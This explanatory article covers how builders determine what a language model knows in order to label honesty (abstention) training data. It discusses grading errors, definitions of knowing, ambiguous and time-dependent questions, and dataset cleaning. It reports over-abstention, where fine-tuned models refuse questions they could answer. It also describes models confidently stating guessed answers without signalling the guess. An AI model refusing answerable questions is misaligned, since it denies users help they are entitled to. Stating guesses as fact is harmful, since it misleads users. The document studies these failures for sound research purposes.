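# Determining what a language model knows in order to label honesty training data

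## What a knowledge label is and why honesty training needs one

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far and repeats that step to build a reply, as Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. The procedure doesn't stop when the model has no information on the subject. If a user asks where an obscure composer was born, the model will usually name a town, and the sentence reads the same whether the town is right or made up. Researchers call a made-up answer a hallucination.

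One remedy is to train the model to answer the questions it knows and say "I don't know" to the rest. Declining to answer is called abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, gives three reasons to abstain: the question may have no answer, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values. Training a model to abstain for the second reason is often called honesty training, in a narrow sense of "honesty" that has little to do with deception. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) defines an honest model as one that answers when it knows the answer and admits when it doesn't.

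Honesty training needs examples of questions the model can answer and questions it can't, so somebody first has to sort the questions. A knowledge label marks a question as "known" or "unknown" for one particular model, the target model, before a builder trains that model on it. Developers of current models still work on abstention. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the K2 Team trained a separate expert on instruction following with abstention.

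### One question through the pipeline

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, used a question in a 2023 talk that can illustrate the simplest version of labelling: "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" The dataset's reference answer is "Solo".

1. The builder puts the question to the target model, with no search engine or reference text to help it, and records the response. Suppose the response is "Rogue One", which is a different Star Wars spin-off.
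2. A grader, meaning a rule or a second model, compares the response with the reference answer and finds no match.
3. The builder labels the question unknown. Had the response been "Solo", the label would have been known.
4. The builder writes the target, the text that the model will learn to imitate. A known question keeps an answer. An unknown question gets "I don't know" or a longer formula to the same effect.
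5. After doing this for thousands of questions, the builder trains the model on the questions and their targets.

Training of this kind, with answers for known questions and refusals for unknown ones, is abstention fine-tuning.

Published versions differ in how they label questions and in what they train the model to say. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asks each question once and compares the prediction with the reference answer. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asks each question ten times and, in its main setting, counts it as known only if all ten responses are right. For training, Cheng and colleagues keep one of the model's own correct responses to each known question and use a fixed sentence for every unknown one, saying that the question is "beyond the scope of my knowledge". The main version of R-Tuning keeps the reference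 answer for every question and adds "I am sure" if the question is known or "I am unsure" if it isn't. The model therefore still learns to state answers it didn't know, with a warning attached. Zhang and colleagues separately test a variant that replaces the answer outright.

Six terms from this process recur throughout the subject:

- **Sampling** draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the **temperature** sets how random the draw is: close to zero the likeliest token nearly always wins, while higher values let less likely tokens through.
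- **Greedy decoding** always takes the likeliest token, so in principle the same prompt gets the same response every time.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** continues the training of an existing model on prompts with fixed targets, raising the probability of each target token given the tokens before it.
- **Preference training** shows the model two responses to one prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method that does this without a separate scoring model.
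- **Reinforcement learning** has the model write its own responses, scores them, and adjusts the model towards responses that score well.

The label matters as much in preference training as in supervised fine-tuning, because it determines whether the model is trained to prefer answering or refusing. For each question labeled known, Cheng and colleagues pair a correct answer with a refusal and mark the answer as preferred. For each question labeled unknown, they pair a refusal with one of the model's wrong answers and mark the refusal as preferred.

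They labelled questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, for Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta that almost never abstained unprompted. By the ten-out-of-ten standard, the model knew 45% of the 11,313 test questions. After supervised fine-tuning, it correctly declined 46% of the test questions, answered 29% correctly and 6% wrongly, and declined the remaining 19% even though they were labelled as known. This last group shows over-abstention, since the model now refused more than two in five of the questions it had known. DPO then brought correct answers back up to 39% of the test set, but correct refusals fell to 39%.

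### Why the label has to describe the model

Yang and colleagues point out that whether a question is known or unknown depends on the model, and they build this into their definition of an honest response. Developers therefore can't label a trivia collection once, marking easy questions known and hard ones unknown, and train every model on the same file. Labels for harmful content can be reused in roughly this way, since people can decide what counts as harmful.

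Let k(x) be 1 if the model knows the answer to question x, and −1 if it doesn't. Let c(x, y) be 1 if the response y is correct, 0 if it is wrong, and −1 if it is an "I don't know". The response counts as honest exactly when

k(x) · c(x, y) = 1.

A wrong response never passes. A correct response passes only if the model knew the answer, and "I don't know" passes only if the model didn't know it. Anyone with the reference answer can work out c, but k changes from model to model, and the labelling job is to find it. Yang and colleagues concede that they cannot observe knowledge directly, because developers rarely disclose their training data and models often fail to use facts that were in it. They instead use whether the model answers correctly as a stand-in for whether it knows the answer.

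Schulman (2023) made an influential early case for labeling what a model knows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk at Berkeley that April. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he pictured the pretrained model as holding something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on that graph. If the graph already contains the fact that Star Wars is science fiction, training the model to answer "Sci-Fi" teaches it to report what it has. But if the graph has no entry for the Han Solo film, training the model to answer "Solo" teaches it to produce a title anyway, which is a bad lesson even though the answer is correct. The people who write training answers can't see the graph, so they can't tell the two cases apart.

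The opposite mistake is to train the model to say "I don't know" where the graph does have an entry, which teaches it to withhold what it knows. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023), an essay that works through Schulman's argument, gives the example of a model trained to copy a GPT model's outputs. The copying model may learn to abstain wherever GPT abstained, even on facts it knows. Cheng and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for two other models, and it declined to answer more of the questions whose answers it knew.

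A forum post from the GPT-3 period, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already given the argument a more exact form. Behaviour cloning is training a model to imitate demonstrations. Suppose the person who writes the demonstrations knows some fact h that the model lacks. The best the model can do is to match the overall distribution of the writer's answers x:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), summed over the possible values of h.

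Sampling from the left-hand side is equivalent to drawing a value of h from the model's own prior and then answering as though that value had been observed. For the Han Solo question, the model picks a plausible film title and states it as confidently as someone who has seen the film. The post adds that nothing in the output shows where the model guessed.

Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections in the comments. The first is that the argument treats the graph as fixed. If fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights, it may add the missing fact, much as pretraining would. This is a fair point about a single question, and Goldberg had allowed that the model may just memorise the question and its answer. But a memorised film title doesn't help the model with the next question, and builders want the training to carry over to questions outside the training data. The habit of producing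 an answer can carry over, so the dispute is about how much the training teaches that habit and how much it teaches individual facts.

The second objection is based on results in the paper on InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. A commenter noted that the supervised models in that paper hallucinated less than the base model and less than the models trained further with reinforcement learning. Another replied that they hallucinated less than the reinforcement learning models only at the largest size. These results are evidence against the general claim that supervised training makes models lie. The case for labels depends only on a narrower claim, that training a model on targets it could not have produced from its own knowledge pushes it towards guessing. Wen and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on facts absent from pretraining raised the risk of hallucination.

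Goldberg concluded that truthful answering requires reinforcement learning, because nobody knows what the model knows. In knowledge labelling, the builder rejects that premise and tries to find out what the model knows. The builder can't read this off the model's weights, but can ask the model questions before training starts.

### Two ways for a label to be wrong

Asking gives an imperfect reading. The label and the model's true state can each take two values, which makes four cases.

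| | The model knows the answer | The model does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Label "known"** (target: an answer) | Correct label. The model learns to state what it knows. | **False-known label.** The model learns to guess. |
| **Label "unknown"** (target: "I don't know") | **False-unknown label.** The model learns to withhold. | Correct label. The model learns to abstain. |

A label error flips the sign of k in Yang and colleagues' notation, so training favours the response that is dishonest under the definition.

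False-known labels usually come from lucky guesses. A model that picks blindly among four options is right a quarter of the time, so one question isn't enough to distinguish luck from knowledge. Grading can also produce them. Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both use rules that look for the reference answer inside the response. If the target model had replied, "The spin-off movie about Han Solo was Rogue One," a bare matching rule would pass it because it contains "Solo". A builder who then uses the reference answer as the training target trains the model on a true statement that it can't support, whereas using the model's own response, as Cheng and colleagues do, trains it on a false one.

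False-unknown labels tend to come from correct answers given in the wrong form. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) identifies both formatting failures and lucky guesses as noise in abstention data, and argues that training on such labels teaches the model a contradictory boundary, which leads to over-refusal or persistent hallucination. In preference training, a false-unknown label can do more harm than losing the example would. If the builder pairs a refusal with a correct response that the grader wrongly failed, and marks the refusal as preferred, training lowers the probability of the correct answer.

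The usual evaluations are poorly suited to catching any of this. An and colleagues and *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) both divide test questions into known and unknown, then score a fine-tuned model on whether it answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained in each group. Both count a question as known if the initial model answered it correctly. A lucky guess by the initial model therefore counts as knowledge, and a fine-tuned model that sensibly abstains on that question is penalized.

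Whether an "unknown" label is false can depend on what "knows" means. Cheng and colleagues' figures imply that at least 2.8% of the test set consisted of questions labeled unknown that the model answered correctly after supervised fine-tuning. Luck may account for some of these answers, but their standard also labels a question unknown when the model gets it right nine times in ten.

### The order of decisions

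A builder therefore has to settle the definition before anything else, and most of the later choices depend on earlier ones.

1. Decide what counts as knowing: one right answer, reliable right answers, or something inside the model that its answers may not show.
2. Remove questions that have no single settled answer, since a wrong response to one of those says little about the model.
3. Choose a grader, and find out how often it fails right answers and passes wrong ones.
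4. Choose the evidence for the label. It can be a single response, repeated responses with a threshold, the model's confidence, or its internal activations. Long answers need a label for each claim, and some builders borrow labels from another model or from people.
5. Estimate how many of the finished labels are wrong, then correct or drop the doubtful ones.
6. Decide when to label again, because fine-tuning changes the model that the labels describe.
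7. Decide whether to use fixed labels at all, or to reward good answers and good abstentions during reinforcement learning. This choice can come first, but it doesn't always remove the need for labels. As Goldberg notes, a model that never says "I don't know" gives reinforcement learning nothing to reward, and one way round that is to begin with some supervised examples of abstention.

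## Deciding what counts as knowing

Yang and colleagues write k(x) = 1 when the model knows the answer to question x. This notation doesn't define what counts as knowing, and researchers have defined it in different ways. For the same model and questions, the choice of definition can change the number of questions counted as known severalfold.

### Right once, right usually, right in every wording

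The loosest test is one correct response. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) trace it to early experiments in which a model counted as knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". They point out that a model may answer Berlin to that sentence but Hamburg when it is reworded. They also compare this test with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, some of which explicitly rule out a lucky guess. Under one, a guess isn't a belief, because a belief has to fit with one's other beliefs. Under another, a guess lacks justification. They surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and the two groups preferred different definitions, so someone labeling honesty training data has no agreed definition to use.

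A stricter test requires the model to answer a question correctly several times. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) sampled five responses per question from Llama 3.2-3B, a small Meta model. On HaluEval, a general question set, the model was right at least once on 52% of the questions, more than half the time on 30%, and all five times on 12%.

Another test varies the wording of the question. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) calls a fact prompt-agnostic if the probability of the correct answer is above a threshold ε, set over 0.5, for every wording. The fact is unanswerable if the probability is below ε for every wording, and prompt-sensitive otherwise. Under these definitions, one successful wording is enough to put a fact inside the model's knowledge boundary. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines a narrower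 "outward" boundary that includes only facts the model gets right in every wording tested. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses several questions to test individual claims from longer answers.

### Ranking the right answer first

All of these tests look at what the model produces. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how the model ranks candidate answers. Pair every correct answer a with every plausible wrong answer ã, call the set of pairs Ω, and let S be any score computed from the model. Then

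K = (1/|Ω|) · Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)], summed over the pairs in Ω,

which is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. (The full definition also averages over rewordings, but the experiment used one wording per question.) A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

The score can be external, computed from the model's output probabilities, or internal, computed from its activations (the numbers it produces while processing text). For the internal score, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to estimate whether an answer is correct. The model has hidden knowledge to the extent that the internal score ranks answers more accurately than the best external score.

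One study tested three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it collected one greedy response and 1,000 samples, and added the reference answer if it hadn't come up. One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, so greedy decoding returns it. With six candidate answers, two of them correct, there are eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to rank.

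| Test of knowing | Result for the Volvo question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy response is correct | "BMW" | Unknown |
| Most samples are correct | "Volvo" has probability 0.012 | Unknown |
| At least one of 1,000 samples is correct | "Volvo" turned up | Known |
| Output probability ranks every pair correctly | 3 of 8 pairs | Unknown |
| The model's own true-or-false verdict ranks every pair correctly | 5 of 8 pairs | Unknown |
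| The probe ranks every pair correctly | 8 of 8 pairs | Known |

The internal score beat every external one for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap in K was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

It is debatable how much of this is hidden. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time and so scored 50%, but a probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. Most of that information was already in the output probabilities. The model's preference for YES over NO was usually stronger when the conclusion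 was valid, and ranking by that preference alone put the valid conclusion first 89% of the time. The preference never fell far enough to produce a NO, but moving the cut-off by one fitted number raised accuracy to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities was less than one percentage point.

This doesn't refute *Inside-Out*, which compares the probe's rankings of answers with the output's, because a misplaced cut-off can't change a ranking. Villuri and colleagues also used synthetic logic and maze problems, not factual recall. But their result does show that when a probe succeeds and the model still answers wrongly, the wrong answers are poor evidence that the model can't use the knowledge in its output.

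### Stored but not recalled

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) draw a similar distinction without looking inside the model, which lets them study commercial systems. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and tested models on each in two ways.

- A fact is **encoded** if the model can supply it when given the article's text up to the missing name. There are two such tasks (continuing the text, and answering a question placed at the end of it), and passing either is enough.
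- A fact is **known** if the model passes all four of a set of questions asked without the article. Two run in the article's direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?).

The model answered each task eight times and passed if more than half of the gradable responses were correct. Encoding was always tested with reasoning switched off, so that the model couldn't work out the answer from other facts.

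GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact needs one pass out of two to count as encoded and four out of four to count as known. The article's text may also reveal some answers, although Calderon and colleagues screened out facts that looked guessable. The difference between rare and popular facts is harder to explain in either of these ways. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, but its recall of the encoded facts fell much further, from 84.6% to 63.3%.

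Calderon and colleagues classify facts, but a builder has to label questions, and a model can answer one question about a fact and fail another. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the article's direction and 74% when asked in reverse, so a builder shouldn't copy a label from one direction to the other. Labels for simple questions also don't carry over to a question that combines them. For 76% of the comparison questions in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a Claude model answered both underlying factual questions correctly, but it still got 19% of those comparisons wrong.

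### The conditions of asking

A model's response depends on more than the question, so a definition of knowing is incomplete until it says how the builder asks.

**Instructions and examples.** *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions they had answered correctly six times out of six. Adding a request to be factual and precise to the prompt made the models fail on 4–12% of these questions, and adding three worked examples with false answers made them fail on 11–24%. Six correct responses don't prove that a model is reliable, so the models would probably have failed on some of these questions under any new prompt.

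Larger models seem less sensitive to phrasing. Calderon and colleagues found no significant overall effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests, but answers to individual questions can change even when the average doesn't. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had people grade GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 factual questions under 12 prompt templates. The grade was the same under all 12 templates for 44 questions (88%), so the label for the other six would depend on the template.

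The answer format affects how much a model appears to know. Hua and colleagues attribute much of the reported sensitivity to prompts to rigid scoring. On a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored it by the probabilities of the answer options, but hardly changed when a second model judged its written answers. Models can also fail to answer in the expected format. Villuri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 85%, below the 93% of the 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. When they restricted it to those two words, it scored 94%. Multiple choice can make a model look more knowledgeable because the model only has to recognise the answer. Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in that format, even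 for models that struggled with reverse questions when they had to answer freely.

A base model, which has had pretraining but no instruction training, may not follow a bare request for an answer. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* therefore puts three example questions with answers before each question, and draws new examples for each of the five samples. Prompts don't transfer reliably between base and chat models. Villuri and colleagues found that their smallest chat model became much worse at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones when they gave it the base model's prompt.

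**Reasoning before the answer.** *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers to mostly simple factual questions with reasoning switched on and off, using up to 100 samples per question. With reasoning on, the models reached correct answers that they almost never produced with it off. On one dataset, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, answered correctly at least once. Part of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. Gemini-2.5-Flash got 20.6% of the questions in one dataset right with reasoning off, and 26.2% when its reasoning was replaced by "Let me think." repeated to the usual length, though real reasoning still did better. The rest of the benefit comes largely from recalling related facts before answering, but wrong final answers were more common when the model had made up some of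 those facts.

Reasoning seems mainly to help models find facts they have already stored. In Calderon and colleagues' tests of models built for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that weren't encoded. How well a model recalls facts with reasoning also depends on the prompt. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and showed that they don't do their best recall by default.

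### Should hidden knowledge count as known?

The case for counting a fact as known even if the model sometimes gets it wrong starts with Schulman's argument that a model shouldn't learn to withhold a fact it has. Simhi and colleagues also found that telling models to be factual regardless of any problems in the text corrected 9–51% of errors on questions the models had otherwise known, but about 3% at most on questions they had never answered correctly. Labeling both groups unknown treats errors that a prompt can sometimes fix as missing knowledge.

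However, users only get what the model produces. In the *Inside-Out* experiment, greedy decoding was right 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to pick the best of 1,000 samples raised this only to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the candidates, so even heavy sampling failed to produce most of the hidden knowledge. If a builder labels a question known when the model doesn't produce the answer even with heavy sampling, the builder has to use the reference answer as the training target. That might teach the model to retrieve stored facts, or to guess. Neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Calderon and colleagues trained a model on such answers to find out.

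*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* acknowledges that failing to generate a fact differs from not knowing it, but still treats a fact as unknown if the model can't produce it under typical conditions. This is the better default for abstention fine-tuning because the label then predicts whether the model will answer correctly. If there is good evidence that a model has stored a fact but can't recall it, leaving the question out of the training data avoids teaching the model either to guess or to withhold what it knows. A more ambitious option is to improve recall before labeling. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports that reinforcement learning can teach models to recall more of what they have stored.

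### Matching the conditions to deployment

If the label is meant to predict behaviour in use, the builder should ask the questions with the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), chat format, answer format and reasoning setting that users will have. A product that runs both with and without reasoning needs a label for each mode, since the model will know the answers to some questions in only one. A base model can't be tested this way, because it needs example questions that the finished product won't have. Varying those examples at least keeps the label from depending on one set.

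One of Simhi and colleagues' questions shows what is at stake: "What is the national animal of Greenland?"

1. They gave Llama-3.1-8B three ordinary examples and then the question. The greedy response was "Polar bear", which is the reference answer, and five further samples agreed. The label is known, and the training target is "Polar bear".
2. They then replaced the three examples with one, plus a request for factual and precise answers. The greedy response was now "Arctic fox". A builder who labels from one response would mark the question unknown and train the model to say "I don't know".

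If the product will use the first prompt, the question counts as known. If it will use something like the second, "unknown" describes what users would get, although the builder should sample more than one response before relying on that label. But the model can produce the answer when given the first prompt, so changing the product's prompt would be better than training the model to abstain.

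## Removing questions that have no single settled answer

Many questions in public datasets have no single settled answer, so a response that differs from the reference answer may still be right. Grading against the reference counts that response as a failure anyway, and the model gets a false-unknown label on a question it can answer correctly. By contrast, a builder who asks for the national animal of Greenland and gets "Arctic fox" can be fairly sure that the response is wrong.

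A question has no single settled answer when it can be read in more than one way, when its answer depends on when or where it is asked, or when good sources disagree.

### Two right answers to one question

Natural Questions is a widely used collection of questions that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 of these questions. The workers found more than one answer for 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. The share was lower for the training questions, at 47%, probably because only one worker checked each question and missed some answers.

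In a sample of 100 items, the most common problem (39%) was an unclear reference to an event, such as the marriage of Meredith and Derek in *Grey's Anatomy*, who marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. Another 23% had an unclear reference to a person or thing. For example, "Clay Matthews" could mean Clay Matthews Jr., who made 69.5 sacks in his American football career, or Clay Matthews III, who made 91.5. People often miss such problems until they research the question. Min and colleagues found that pairs of the original annotators of the Natural Questions test set agreed on the answer only 49.2% of the time, though this counted different wordings of the same answer as disagreement.

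Now take the question "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film had its premiere in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Suppose the dataset lists only 16 November, and the target model knows both dates and gives each half the time. No response is ever wrong, but the measured accuracy is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

When each response has a 50% chance of being marked correct, a label based on one response is equally likely to be "known" or "unknown". If the builder requires ten correct responses out of ten, as Cheng and colleagues did, the chance of a "known" label falls to 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so the question will almost certainly be wrongly labeled "unknown".

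Disagreement among the responses gives the same false impression. Two random responses differ with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is as high as it can go with two answers. The entropy, a standard measure of spread, is also at its maximum for two answers:

H = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) = log 2 ≈ 0.69.

Semantic entropy, a confidence measure that groups responses by meaning, would give the same value. A model guessing between the right date and a wrong one would also produce that value.

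A cleverer calculation on the responses can't separate these cases, as Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues proved in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025). They write p for the model's distribution over answers and p\* for the true distribution of correct answers, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p).

The left side is the cross-entropy. H(p\*) is the uncertainty that belongs to the question, often called aleatoric. The KL term measures how far the model's distribution p is from the true distribution p\*. It represents the model's ignorance, often called epistemic uncertainty. For the film question, p splits evenly between two dates. If both dates are valid, p\* is the same even split, so H(p\*) is log 2 and the model's ignorance is zero. If only one date is valid, H(p\*) is zero and the ignorance is log 2. The total and p are the same in both cases,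 and p is all that the builder can observe by sampling.

Tomov and colleagues tested existing uncertainty measures on questions with several legitimate answers that no clarification would narrow down, such as naming a princess in *Frozen*, and performance fell to nearly random. The arithmetic is the same whatever the reason a question has two answers.

The even split is a convenient example but may not be the usual case. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one missing a key detail, so that nobody could answer it without clarification. They ran 16 uncertainty measures on five models. Allowing several answers raised the uncertainty scores of correct responses, as the arithmetic predicts. Removing the detail lowered the scores, which fell below those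 for questions the models had simply got wrong. The models almost never asked what the user meant, and instead settled on one reading and answered with apparent confidence.

This is worse for a builder than the even split. Let r be the share of responses that follow the dataset's reading, and suppose the model answers correctly under whichever reading it takes. Its measured accuracy is then r. If the model always takes the question to be about the premiere, r = 0. Its ten responses are identical and correct under that reading, but all ten are marked wrong, and the builder sees no disagreement that would suggest a problem with the question.

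The results in *MAQA* (2024), an earlier dataset of questions with several answers, are consistent with this. Uncertainty measures lost much less accuracy on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions than on questions that really had several answers.

### Checking the question separately

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Semantic Volume* that variation in a model's responses reflects the model's limits only once ambiguity in the question has been ruled out. Their detector therefore examines only the question. A language model writes 20 variations on the question, an embedding model turns each into a vector, and the spread of the vectors is the ambiguity score. They tuned the cut-off on 100 labelled examples. The detector worked better than asking models directly whether a question was ambiguous, but it did less well on AmbigQA than on a second benchmark.

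*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) draws a distinction that may explain the difference. Some questions are visibly incomplete, such as "Who won?" Others look complete to anyone who lacks the relevant knowledge. For example, the wording of the Clay Matthews question doesn't show that the name could refer to two people.

*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes other methods, which generate several clarified versions of a question and measure how much the output varies between them. A builder can use the same idea to find out what the model knows, by asking ten times for the date of the London premiere and ten times for the date of the cinema release. If the answers to each version are consistent and correct, the model knows both dates, and the earlier variation came from the question. If they still vary, the model is probably unsure. The main weakness is that somebody has to think of the possible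 readings first.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) keeps the uncertainty score but adjusts it with a separate ambiguity signal. This suits a system that must decide whether to trust an answer as it comes in. Someone preparing training data has time to fix an ambiguous question, which is better than adjusting the score to account for the ambiguity.

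### Answers that depend on when and where

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) estimates that about 16.5% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset have answers that depend on when or where the question is asked. Annotators easily overlook these questions because they take the present and their own country for granted. Time-dependent questions made up at least 10% of every dataset Zhang and Choi examined. For a large share of them, the previous answer had stayed true for about a year.

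Three dates matter: when somebody recorded the reference answer, when the model's training data ends (its cutoff), and when a user asks the question. One of Zhang and Choi's questions is how many seasons *American Horror Story* has. Their answer is 9 for September 2017 and 10 for September 2019. Suppose a user asks this question at a time when the answer is 10, and the model gives the answer that was true at its cutoff.

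| Reference answer | Model's answer | True answer at use | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (old) | 9 (old cutoff) | 10 | Known | **False-known.** The model learns to state an outdated number. |
| 9 (old) | 10 (recent cutoff) | 10 | Unknown | **False-unknown.** The model is right and the dataset is out of date. |
| 10 (recent) | 9 (old cutoff) | 10 | Unknown | Correct. The model lacks the current answer. |
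| 10 (recent) | 10 (recent cutoff) | 10 | Known | Correct until the answer changes again. |

Natural Questions dates from about 2018, so using its answers to label a current model will mostly produce false unknowns, where the model gives a newer, correct answer that the grader marks wrong. False knowns are harder to notice because the model gives the same outdated answer as the dataset, and the grader marks it correct.

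Zhang and Choi graded a model with no search access, trained on text up to February 2019, against answers from February 2021. It correctly answered 28.8% of the questions whose answers hadn't changed since 2018, and 5.3% of those whose answers had. Labels based on the updated answers would mostly be "unknown", which would be accurate for a user in 2021.

Matching the current answer doesn't prove that a model has current knowledge. *FreshLLMs* (Vu et al., 2023) gives the example of the latest Emmy award for best drama series. *Succession* was the most recent winner when Vu and colleagues wrote, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could give the right answer from outdated knowledge. A model's published cutoff isn't a safe guide either, since they found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had seen some information from after theirs.

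Vu and colleagues sorted the 600 questions in their dataset, FreshQA, by whether the answer almost never changes, changes over several years, or changes within a year or so. A fourth group has false premises, such as a question asking in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he wasn't allowed to play. They left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, and gave each of the others a date for its next review. A label on a changing fact needs a review date too. Questions can also move between groups, since one about how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse has a false premise only while he is unmarried.

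In tests without search in April 2023, GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of the questions whose answers change quickly, and ChatGPT refused 16%. Those refusals are weak evidence of what either model had stored. GPT-4 may have stored last year's answer and declined to give it, which is reasonable when the answer may have changed.

Differences in location cause the same mismatches. The answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 in the United States and 1 October 1996 in Nigeria. Zhang and Choi gave models questions like this without specifying a location. A search-based system matched the American answer in 23.8% of 42 cases and the answer for rarely mentioned places in 2.9% of 240. If the reference answer is American, the labels will suit only American users.

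### Writing and cleaning questions for one answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Every question was required to have a single, indisputable answer that wouldn't change.

- Writers had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", since Barack and Michelle Obama met both in Chicago and at a law firm.
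- They had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".
- For television, games and sport, they usually had to name a point in time, such as a season of the programme. Tacking on "as of 2023" wasn't allowed, because it would make the questions contrived.

A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer. Wei and colleagues dropped a question if the two answers differed, if the second person thought the answer was disputable or likely to change, or if the supporting pages all came from one website.

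As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the surviving questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Fifteen of these were the grader's mistakes and thirteen were the third person's. The other 28, about 3% of the 1,000 questions, exposed faults in the data. Some questions were still ambiguous, such as one about the distance between two cities that didn't specify by road or by air. Another had two correct answers, because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. In other cases the sources conflicted. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

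Conflicting sources pose a different problem from ambiguity. Both film dates are right, but at most one of the two dates given for Nixon's retirement can be, and rewording the question won't resolve the conflict. A model trained on both pages may well split its responses between the two dates, and it will appear not to know the answer to a question that the reference works haven't settled either.

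Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned the set again in *SimpleQA Verified*, comparing the original sources with answers from models that could search the web. From 1,218 questions that had survived other filters, they removed 101 that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and 44 whose sources gave numbers too far apart. The removed questions made up 12% of the total, four times the earlier estimate. They added a range of acceptable answers to the remaining numerical questions where requiring an exact match made no sense. For example, they accepted any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 for a count of 8,282 United Nations volunteers.

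These repairs made Gemini 2.5 Pro seem to know more. Its score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those it attempted. Removing the disputed questions raised that score from 54.0% to 56.5%, and then adding the number ranges raised it to 58.4%.

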